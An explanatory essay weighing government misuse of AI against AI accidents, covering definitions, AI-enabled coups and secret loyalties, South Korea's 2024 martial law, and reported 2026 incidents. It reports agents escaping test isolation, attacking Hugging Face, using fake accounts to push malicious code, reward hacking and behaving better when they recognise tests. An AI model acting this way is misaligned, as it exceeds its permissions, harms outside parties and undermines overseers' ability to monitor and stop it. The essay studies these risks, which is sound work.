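# Government misuse of AI and AI accidents: which is the greater threat

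## What counts as misuse by a government and what counts as an accident

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need human intelligence, such as writing text, recognising faces or finding flaws in computer code. Private companies build most of the strongest systems. Governments buy them, adapt them or build their own, and use them to fight, spy, police and run public services. People who worry about where this leads tend to fear either that a government will use AI on purpose to attack, sabotage, deceive or repress, or that an AI system will do serious harm nobody intended. They disagree about which is the greater threat, and some think the question itself is a poor one.

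That disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what words mean. Writers draw the line between misuse and accident in different places, and "greater" can mean at least four things.

### The terms

A model is the program at the core of an AI system, and it learns its abilities from large amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, meaning that it can do many kinds of task and not just one, such as playing chess. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. A person who asks a chatbot for a fraudulent email still decides whether to send it, but an agent can pick the recipient, write the email, send it and log in with the password that comes back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, points out that an agent's failures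 can do harm before any human can step in. Agents are also useful to attackers because they need so little direction.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes what was already the usual practice of dividing AI's dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse means people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse more narrowly as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" and explicitly excludes accidents and incompetent use. It also calls misuse a contentious and political concept, since somebody has to decide what counts as harmful. This is a bigger problem with governments than with fraudsters, because an intelligence service regards stealing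 a rival's files as its job, while the rival regards it as an attack. The only even-handed course is to judge an act by what it does to the people affected, and to call it the same thing whether a democracy or a dictatorship commits it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google's AI laboratory, gives a third definition, in which misuse happens when a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". This suits a company that sells access to a model and worries about its customers, but it fits badly when the government is the developer. If an army trains its own hacking model and then hacks with it, the attack is not misuse under this wording, because the army is the developer and intended the harm.

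For governments, the distinction between misuse and accident has to depend on the people directing the AI system, whoever built it. Misuse is harm from the system that they intended or knowingly accepted, including harm they foresaw but did not want. An accident is harm from the system that they neither intended nor knowingly accepted, even if they were careless.

The words about carelessness are there because "accident" can sound like an excuse. Commenters under David Krueger's post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* understood part of his complaint to be that negligent harm falls between the two categories. One of them, Rohin Shah, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

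Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended, is one of several sources of accidents. Shah and colleagues distinguish it from mistakes, such as an agent running a power grid overloading a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They attribute harm to misalignment if the reason for it was present in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle have predicted the harm. They attribute it to a mistake if the reason lay in the surroundings and nobody had given the system that information, as when a chatbot jokes about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral. The distinction matters because better capabilities and ordinary safety engineering reduce mistakes, whereas a misaligned system may become harder to supervise as it becomes more capable.

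Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes an active form, in which systems undermine the people overseeing them, from a passive one, in which people hand over so many decisions that they lose control. The active form requires a system able to defeat oversight, a tendency to do so, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but a misaligned system that its operators can still switch off remains under control.

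Structural risk is the danger created when AI changes incentives and competition, even if no single person or system is at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the railways of 1914. According to one disputed account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. The AI counterpart might be software that lets one nuclear power track another's missile submarines. Both sides would then have a reason to strike early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI weapon.

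### Who counts as the government

Armed forces, intelligence agencies, police and civilian ministries plainly count as government actors. Contractors count when they work on a government's behalf. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, describes state actors as those "acting on behalf of a government body", which covers a private firm that writes malware for a government. An AI company that only sells a government a subscription does not count.

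Acts by proxies are harder to classify. Hacking crews, militias and paid commenters may take no formal orders from a government that arms them, shelters them or leaves them alone because their work suits it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the loose phrase "state-associated attackers" for such hackers. It helps to ask whether the government directed or paid for the act and, if it did neither, whether it knew of the activity and could have stopped it. A gang that the police have tried and failed to catch is not a proxy. The further an act is from a direct order, the weaker the proof usually is, so the amount of harm counted against a government depends partly on attribution, which means establishing who was behind an operation and how sure one can be.

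Deciding that a government was responsible does not decide that the harm was misuse. Governments have accidents too.

### Four invented cases

- An intelligence agency sends an agent into a foreign ministry's network to steal treaty papers. The agent copies the papers and does nothing else.
- The same agent also spreads, through software that many organisations share, to a hospital that nobody at the agency chose. The hospital loses its patient records for a week.
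- A welfare ministry buys a system to judge claims for benefits. Its testers warn that the system rejects many valid claims. The minister launches it on schedule, and thousands of people lose their income.
- A private laboratory tests a model's hacking skills on a practice network. The model finds a way onto the internet and breaks into a real company.

The theft is easy to classify as misuse, because people wanted it and the agent did what they wanted. Critch and Russell sort harms with a chain of five questions about an AI system's creators: whether one group is accountable, whether it expected a large effect, whether it foresaw harm, whether it meant harm, and whether it acted for a state. If every answer is yes, the harm is "state weaponization". They designed the chain for harm to whole societies, but the questions also work on a smaller scale. The theft is hard to classify only under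 definitions that depend on the developer. Shah and colleagues' wording doesn't cover it if the agency built the agent itself, and the chain of questions fits it awkwardly if the agency used an ordinary commercial model whose makers meant no harm.

The break-in by the laboratory's model is an accident by nearly every definition, since nobody at the laboratory wanted it, but it is unclear what kind. If the testers had told the model that every machine it could reach belonged to the exercise, the break-in was a mistake caused by information the model lacked. If the model had enough information to recognise the company as a bystander and attacked anyway, the break-in was a case of misalignment. Neither is a loss of control as long as the staff can halt the model.

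The definitions can give different answers about the hospital, because the agency intended the operation but not this result. A person who judges by the operation will call the whole affair misuse, while one who judges by the particular harm will call the hospital an accident. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies the worst outcomes AI might bring, describes a similar case on a larger scale. A hacker collective backed by a rogue state releases an adaptive computer virus against an enemy's financial system. The virus spreads around the world into commerce, healthcare and defence, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money. The overview lists this as misuse because it counts any catastrophe caused mainly by human decision-making as misuse, and uses "accident" for events such as a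 takeover by a misaligned AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wording suggests that it was an accident, since the AI behaved in a way nobody intended.

If the test is what the agency's staff intended or knowingly accepted, the answer depends on what they knew. The hospital's loss is also misuse if engineers had warned that the agent would copy itself far beyond the target. If the spread surprised everyone, the case includes an act of misuse and an accident that resulted from it, and a fair record would list both and note the link. A third party can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions on a website the agent reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. If a third party had steered the agent into the hospital that way, the misuse there would be the third party's.

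The definitions differ most on how to classify the ministry's benefits system. Martin counts this sort of reckless deployment as misuse. In a scenario titled "Misaligned Metrics", companies rush unreliable AI products to market, and public bodies use them in criminal justice and to decide who gets welfare. This causes a great deal of harm, though nobody intends it. Martin argues that existing training and testing methods would be more than enough to deal with the faults, so the cause is a human choice to use poorly tested models where the stakes are high.

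Others would classify the same events differently. Anderljung and Hazell do not count incompetent use as misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, which describes wrongful rejections exactly. Shah and colleagues give automated systems that turn down loan applicants from minority groups as an example of misalignment, and a benefits system with a similar bias would also qualify. Critch and Russell have a separate class, "willful indifference", for creators who foresee a harm and let it happen as a side effect of some other aim.

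Zwetsloot and Dafoe would also want to know about the minister's deadline. They discuss a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a person. The car had detected the victim in time to brake, so commentators were wrong when they first blamed faulty vision. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

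Under the test of knowing acceptance, a minister who understood the warning and launched anyway has committed misuse. If the minister never saw the warning, or honestly disbelieved it, the result is an accident, though perhaps a disgraceful one. Outsiders often cannot tell which happened, because the evidence is a memo in the government's own files. Much also depends on how misuse is defined. Someone using Martin's definition will find more misuse than someone using Anderljung and Hazell's, even if they agree about what happened in every case.

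### Four meanings of "greater"

One danger can be greater than another because it has done more harm so far. This meaning comes closest to a plain count, but the data are poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that systematic data on frequency and severity remain limited even for the criminal misuse of AI, where individual cases are well known. Governments also have strong reasons to hide both their covert operations and their failed systems. And past harm gives little guidance about events that have never happened.

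One threat can be greater than the other in the sense that it is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Comparing them this way requires a time span and a threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. Shah and colleagues set the threshold at incidents grave enough to "significantly harm humanity". Martin uses a higher one, existential catastrophe, in which humanity irreversibly loses its long-term potential. Which threat ranks first could depend on the threshold.

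A threat can also be greater because it would be worse if it happened. Martin scores likelihood and severity separately from 1 to 10, based on intuition by his own account, and gives "Misaligned Metrics" 7 for plausibility but only 2 for severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives loss of control nearly the opposite profile: uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. The usual way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. Suppose one danger has a 10% chance of killing a million people and another has a 1% chance of killing a hundred million. The first is ten times as likely, but the second has ten times the expected deaths, one million against 100,000. Two people can agree on all four numbers and still disagree about which danger is "greater". Deaths are also not the only measure of severity, since a permanent dictatorship might kill fewer people than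 a war and still be worse.

Finally, a danger can be greater in the sense that it better deserves the next year of a researcher's time or the next million dollars. This depends less on the size of the danger than on how much harm the extra effort would prevent. If another year of work would cut the larger danger above by a hundredth of one per cent, it would save 100 expected lives. If the same year would cut the smaller danger by one per cent, because hardly anybody has worked on it, it would save 1,000. Work on one danger can also affect the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for keeping AI systems aligned with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although techniques that avoid this are possible in principle. A system that reliably follows instructions will follow them for a secret police force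 too, so added misuse may offset some of the benefit of a year spent preventing accidents.

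## The case that governments are the greater danger

An obedient AI system is only as safe as the person it obeys. People who fear governments more than accidents start from this idea and add several claims about how governments differ from other users of AI. No single source makes the whole argument. Joe Burton, a professor at Lancaster University, contributed the historical part in *AI: the real threat may be the way that governments choose to use it* (The Conversation, 2023). *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a forum essay, argues that people will deliberately do great harm with AI before misalignment becomes the main problem. The most detailed part comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought.

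At full strength, the argument runs like this:

1. Governments hold powers that nobody else has. They command armies, punish people, watch whole populations and keep their own actions secret. Burton stresses surveillance and military force. Forethought's writers add that a head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to demand that military AI obey.
2. Governments can get the best AI. Forethought's writers cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. A government can pay, demand access on national security grounds, or merge a country's AI projects into one under its own control.
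3. Nobody stands above a government to punish it. Burton expects some states to sign up to rules on AI and then ignore them.
4. Governments have a record of abusing AI. This is Burton's main point.
5. Making AI obedient does not help when the person giving the orders is the problem. The forum essay and Forethought's report both depend on this.

So, the argument concludes, what governments do with AI on purpose is a greater danger than anything AI does by accident.

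The record in premise 4 covers about twenty years and several kinds of state. Burton describes how China uses facial recognition, social media algorithms and censorship to control its population, and how it uses AI in its oppression of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. He also cites the 2013 disclosures, which showed that the US government had built automated tools to sift people's internet use, reportedly with British access. Police in many countries now use facial recognition, and programs that predict where crime will happen often lead police to send extra officers into minority neighbourhoods. Burton adds that governments could use the fear of superintelligent AI as an excuse to grab power, in which case worrying about accidents would make misuse easier.

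The forum essay argues for premise 5 on the grounds that AI improves step by step, so people will have very capable systems before anyone has a superhuman one, and some of them will use those systems for harm. It gives the example of image generators. The makers of DALL-E blocked pornography and pictures of famous people, and when the similar Stable Diffusion came out, those were among the first things people made with it. But most of the culprits in the essay are private actors, such as a jilted lover, terrorists and pranksters. The essay supports a claim about people in general, and the argument needs premises 1 to 3 to reach a conclusion about governments.

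### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

The first four premises are only that governments do serious harm and that AI will help them do more. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how this could become a catastrophe through an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI does work that once needed many willing people.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson describes two ways coups happen without AI. In a military coup, officers use troops to take power abruptly. In an executive coup, a country's leader removes the checks on their own power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. Davidson bases his account of military coups on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which holds that plotters win by convincing the rest of the armed forces that they have already won. Soldiers want to avoid fighting each other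 and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters take the radio station, announce victory and count on nobody contradicting them. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest don't know how their colleagues feel.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they almost never happen in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought's report describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle.

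Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. A leader could replace them with AI systems that answer to the leader alone. In one imagined scenario, an army buys robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and in the rush the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots would then obey some illegal orders. Davidson is not confident that the text of the US constitution would forbid such an army, though he thinks it would clearly violate the constitution's intent. Today's drones do not check whether an order is legal, so a president could present obedience as normal practice. By Singh's logic, the loyal robots could even be a minority, provided that the rest do nothing in a crisis.

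Someone could also give an AI system a secret loyalty, meaning that its training makes it serve a particular person's interests without others knowing. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company replaces the research staff with AI systems that follow orders, then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation does the same to its successors, and eventually one of them designs or runs military equipment. The army would test what it bought, but the tampering would have happened long before, and the system might have been trained to pass. Researchers have already built demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide their goals until they can act on them, though in early 2025 this sort of deception was still basic and easy to discover.

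The remaining way to seize power is through exclusive access to AI abilities that nobody else can match. If a handful of people control AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, they could hack an army's autonomous weapons and turn some of them on the government. Or they could have automated factories build a private force, with no human workers to report it. "AI-Enabled Coups" argues that access is likely to narrow because rising costs and government-led mergers would leave fewer projects, and automation would leave fewer people inside each project who need the strongest models. A leader with such access could also ask a superhuman AI adviser how to get loyal robots past the legislature, or how to hide an AI's secret loyalty from auditors.

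### Who got in the way in Seoul

South Korea shows how much a coup can depend on the middle ranks. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The constitution allowed the National Assembly to demand an end to it, so Yoon sent troops and police to stop lawmakers from voting to end it. According to the Constitutional Court's ruling, he told the army to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" (translation in Korea Pro, *Full text*, 2025).

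The top commanders went along with martial law. In September 2026 a Seoul court found five of them guilty of key roles in an insurrection and sentenced them to between nine and 18 years in prison, as The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026, and an appeal court is reviewing the case.

The resistance came from further down the chain of command. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names some of those who resisted. The special forces' helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times because the special forces gave no clear answer about the flights' purpose, which delayed them by about 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, under orders to bring the lawmakers out, told the troops to wait on the far side of a bridge.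 At the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers.

The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) also reports that a brigade commander kept the live ammunition instead of handing it out. Soldiers sent to the election commission stalled by eating instant noodles at a convenience store, according to a lawmaker's account in The Korea Times (2024). Parliament voted to lift martial law at 01:02, and the troops withdrew soon afterwards. The airspace colonel served in the Capital Defense Command, whose chief was sentenced to 15 years, and the lawyers served in Defense Counterintelligence, whose chief was sentenced to 18 years.

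Police sealed off the parliament, and some lawmakers had to climb walls to get in. The soldiers who entered the election commission confiscated staff members' phones and recorded its computer systems. The Constitutional Court said the vote succeeded because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties" by soldiers and police. Without these, the vote might have had little effect. A South Korean president ignored a similar vote in 1952, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*.

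No colonel could have stopped Yoon alone, but his orders had to pass through many people, and enough of them were slow to act. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that AI will remove this check. An automated airspace desk that accepted any flight with the president's authorisation would have cleared the helicopters at once, and robots would not have stopped to eat.

The example partly weakens the argument, though, because a rule-following program could have made the same check as Kim, and intimidation wouldn't work on a program that rejects every flight without a stated purpose. Human loyalty also failed badly at the top that night. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, says that Yoon's politicisation of the security services helped make this possible, so a leader can shape the loyalties of people as well as machines. The biggest change automation makes is that fewer people get to decide.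 In Seoul, officers in several commands each chose whether to obey. With an automated force, whoever writes the rules makes that choice once for every unit, possibly years in advance.

The prison terms also count against premise 3, at least in a democracy, because courts punished a president and his generals. The courts were able to do so because the coup had failed.

### How far beyond today's AI

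Forethought's report says AI would need "capabilities far beyond those we see today" to raise the risk of coups notably. It describes systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. AI has advanced quickly since the report was written in April 2025, but armies still depend on people. In July 2026, South Korea's army was only testing squads that combine soldiers with AI-enabled drones, legged robots and autonomous vehicles, according to the OECD's *South Korean Army Tests AI-Enabled Manned-Unmanned Combat Squads* (2026).

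Davidson expected AI to become good at persuasion before strategic planning, because training data contain many conversations that show what persuades people, while lessons about long political struggles are harder to extract.

Some of the argument does not depend on robots or a coup. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce minor laws only against opponents, or watch far more people. Leaders are already interested in handing official work to AI. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) describes the Trump administration's plan to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules, and mentions similar proposals in Ohio, Virginia and the US Congress. Revising rules is ordinary government business, but it would once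 have occupied many officials, some of whom would presumably have objected or stalled.

A military coup might not need a whole robot army. Kim's airspace job would be far easier to automate than an infantry battalion, and a few people in jobs like his caused much of the delay in Seoul. For one person to rule without any human supporters would take AI and robots well beyond today's. A head of state who meets less resistance than Yoon did is a nearer prospect, though less certain to lead to catastrophe.

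### Heads of state and heads of companies

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name the leaders of frontier AI projects as likely plotters alongside heads of state and military officials, and they consider the project leaders the greatest risk for secret loyalties. An AI company has its own strongest models by default, whereas a president would have to intervene in their development to get exclusive use of them. Three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a 2026 article.

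Arms manufacturers have had fighter planes for a century, and Davidson knows of no case in which they used them to overthrow a government. Davidson offers two explanations: the planes need pilots, who are trained by the air force and committed to the rule of law, and several manufacturers would have to conspire. Both obstacles could disappear if weapons need no crews and one company's AI designs most of them.

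A company has a harder technical job, however. A president can publicly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief and defend the demand as legitimate. A chief executive has to hide the AI's loyalty from employees, customers and outside testers, and keep it hidden, because someone might run a newly invented test on a stored copy of the model five years later. Davidson also expects an army to use hundreds of specialised systems rather than one chatbot, with military engineers checking the designs, and it may be too difficult to make them all answer to one person. He sees considerations on both sides and doesn't settle which kind of coup is more likely.

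The answer matters because a chief executive's coup is misuse, but it becomes misuse by a government only if it succeeds. If company leaders are about as dangerous as heads of state, the argument supports the forum essay's broad claim about people better than a claim about governments. Premise 2 also looks weaker, since private companies build the best systems and a government has to buy or commandeer them.

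Governments already have armies and police forces, and no company begins with either, which still favours putting governments first. Davidson thinks fairly autocratic countries such as China and Russia face a very large risk of an executive coup, because their leaders have already completed at least half of the steps. He thinks democracies are at risk too. He cites Hungary as a recent case of a government gradually removing the checks on itself, and notes that many commentators see the same happening in the United States.

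### From abuse to catastrophe

The record in premise 4 consists of surveillance, policing, propaganda and war. Some of it is terrible, especially in Xinjiang, but none of it came close to ending humanity or permanently determining its future. Past abuse is good evidence that governments will do serious harm with AI, but it is less clear whether it is strong evidence that they will cause a catastrophe.

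The Future Fund, a grant-maker, estimated that if someone builds human-level AI by 2070, there is a 15% chance that loss of control then leads to extinction or drastically curtails humanity's future. When pressed by readers, the forum essay's author objected that this assumes humanity first survives the deliberate use of weaker systems to cause harm, and put the figure "well below 5%". If deliberate harm accounted for the whole drop, humanity's chance of surviving it would have to be less than one in three, since a third of 15% is 5%. The author also mentions other reasons, such as a moratorium that slows AI research, but gives no number for any of them, so the estimate is hard to check.

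One commenter replied that deliberate harm would stop humanity from reaching the later danger only if it were itself existential, which the commenter doubted. The author answered that somebody could tell every new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity, and that this instruction would become dangerous at least a little sooner than an innocent one. The commenter thought the gap would be too short to matter.

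That exchange doesn't fit governments well, because hardly any ruler wants everyone dead. Plenty want more power, and the catastrophe Forethought's writers fear is a ruler whom nobody can ever remove. With enough AI, the leaders of a coup could replace even their closest allies and stay in power indefinitely. If the coup happened in the country with the most advanced AI, they might go on to dominate other countries. But *Extreme power concentration*, by Hadshar, one of the report's authors, says the path from seizing one institution to making all the important decisions about the future might be long, since no institution has that much power today.

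The objection from history has a good reply. Past rulers depended on soldiers, clerks and taxpayers who could refuse to cooperate, so their abuses may understate what they would have done without needing such people. This is persuasive about motive, but it means history can't show how large the harm would be, because no ruler has ever governed alone. Premise 4 then shows only that rulers have the motive, and the prediction of catastrophe depends on a forecast about AI, much as it does for people who worry about misalignment.

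The people who made that forecast don't put governments first. Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second in importance, behind a takeover by AI itself, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which published Hadshar's article, also puts AI takeover at the top of its list. Davidson treats the two threats as partly linked. A president who knew that an AI army was misaligned would be unwise to use it, but one who wrongly believed it was loyal might stage a coup with it and later lose power to it, in which case the government's misuse would have led to the accident.

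## The case that accidents are the greater danger

Rob Bensinger, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, would call it an accident if a president lost power to a misaligned army. He argues that if someone tries to become dictator and can't make the AI obey, their intentions don't matter, because events will look much as they would after any other accident. A ruler has to control an AI before misusing it, so people who hold this view can accept most of the case against governments and still say that control comes first.

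Bensinger's point is more useful for deciding what to call the disaster than for preventing it, because nobody would have built the army without the president's ambition.

Accidents can happen without a dictator, even to people who are working hard to avoid them, so replacing bad leaders with good ones doesn't remove the danger. Any developer of a capable model could cause an accident by failing to notice a flaw, whereas a coup plotter needs a position near the top of a state or a company.

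Bensinger dislikes the word "accident" mainly because it sounds minor, like breaking a plate. Survivors can rebuild after most disasters. In the worst AI accident, a system would escape human control and resist every attempt to correct it, and there might be nobody able to rebuild. Accidents differ less from misuse in this respect if Forethought's writers are right that AI could make a ruler impossible to remove. Bensinger considers global totalitarianism a small but real risk even if researchers solve alignment.

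For years these were mostly arguments about future systems. In 2026 developers began to report accidents that bear on them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models to decide what safeguards they needed. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated computer with no internet access and break into a practice program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

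Many of the agents got stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, and they looked for ways to cheat. Their search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and agents did so even though they recognised that it was outside their task. One reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, paused, and went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO". A few refused to take part. Most of the agents already had their flags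 but believed that the scoring software would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack was useless.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that they also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

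The delay in noticing is probably more worrying than the damage. A team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much this mattered. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but was not using it on this test. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

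OpenAI then quarantined the model that led the attack, delayed some training and strengthened the isolation of its test computers. It also made the monitoring compulsory whenever models this capable use tools in training or tests. After an alert of the most serious kind, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

METR's inquiry independently supports the account of what the agents did. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI without payment. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own handling of the warnings, so that part of the account comes from the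 company.

### An attack on a real software project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own accident in the same month. It was testing whether people could use the models for cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was supposed to retrieve a flag from a simulated network.

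Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) concludes that the attack did no real-world harm but was still serious.

Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error left the test tasks without an apparent solution, and that AISI had not instructed the models to avoid manipulating people, since it thought their training made the instruction unnecessary.

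That does not fully explain the attack. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results. On Shah and colleagues' distinction, this looks more like misalignment than a mistake, because the model had the information it needed to stop.

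AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default and tightened its isolation and monitoring. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution, put limits in the instructions and monitor runs as they happen.

In a statement quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the institute describes "a shift in the risk landscape", because agents can now do harm without anyone deliberately misusing them. The institute was testing for misuse at the time, which makes its statement a notable concession to people who worry about accidents.

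### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model was supposed to answer a research question inside a restricted training environment. It found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

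According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI considered the escape less serious than its earlier accidents, and its public products kept running. The report also says the model's training already penalised this kind of escape.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and abandoned the run. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Under the rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to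 the internet and communicated between tasks meant to be separate. It is better for OpenAI to find such gaps itself, but the exercise suggests that more remain.

Other developers have had similar trouble. A model Meta was developing hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). By August, every major AI lab had reported a cyber incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

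### How good intentions produce bad habits

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. If a task is broken, or cheating is the easiest way to score, the training rewards cheating, although nobody intended that. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Anthropic tested how far the habit spreads by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test computer, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. It would also give advice on building biological weapons if that satisfied the grading software. Anthropic's released models did not behave this badly in the same simulated hacking tests.

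Careful training helps, but by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults. Some flawed environments had stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. This is good evidence that accidents can happen without anyone intending harm, since the fault came from overworked people trying to do the job properly.

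### How often agents break the rules

The measured rates vary widely with the test. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs, about 8% of the total. Mythos 5's rate was much higher, at nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If those nine runs are among AISI's ten, the other six models went out of scope in only one of their 79 runs.

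A much wider search found very few serious cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. The scan found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others of similar or worse severity. All four happened during hacking tests by one partner, who had left the internet on by mistake. These figures don't show how often Claude behaves well when it has the chance to attack, because only 9.2 million transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look, and in most of the rest the model may have had no chance to attack anybody.

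OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of hacking task and found that the instructions and software surrounding the public ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Suppose that one run in five goes wrong without these safeguards and one in 500 with them. A million runs with them would still produce 2,000 failures. Most people don't ask an AI to hack anything, so this example reveals little about everyday use, but a rare failure can matter when developers run agents in huge numbers.

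Newer models have behaved better in AISI's tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training has improved or because the models recognise that they are in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If recognition explains much of the improvement, the newest figures make the models look safer than they are.

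### Whether ordinary controls would be enough

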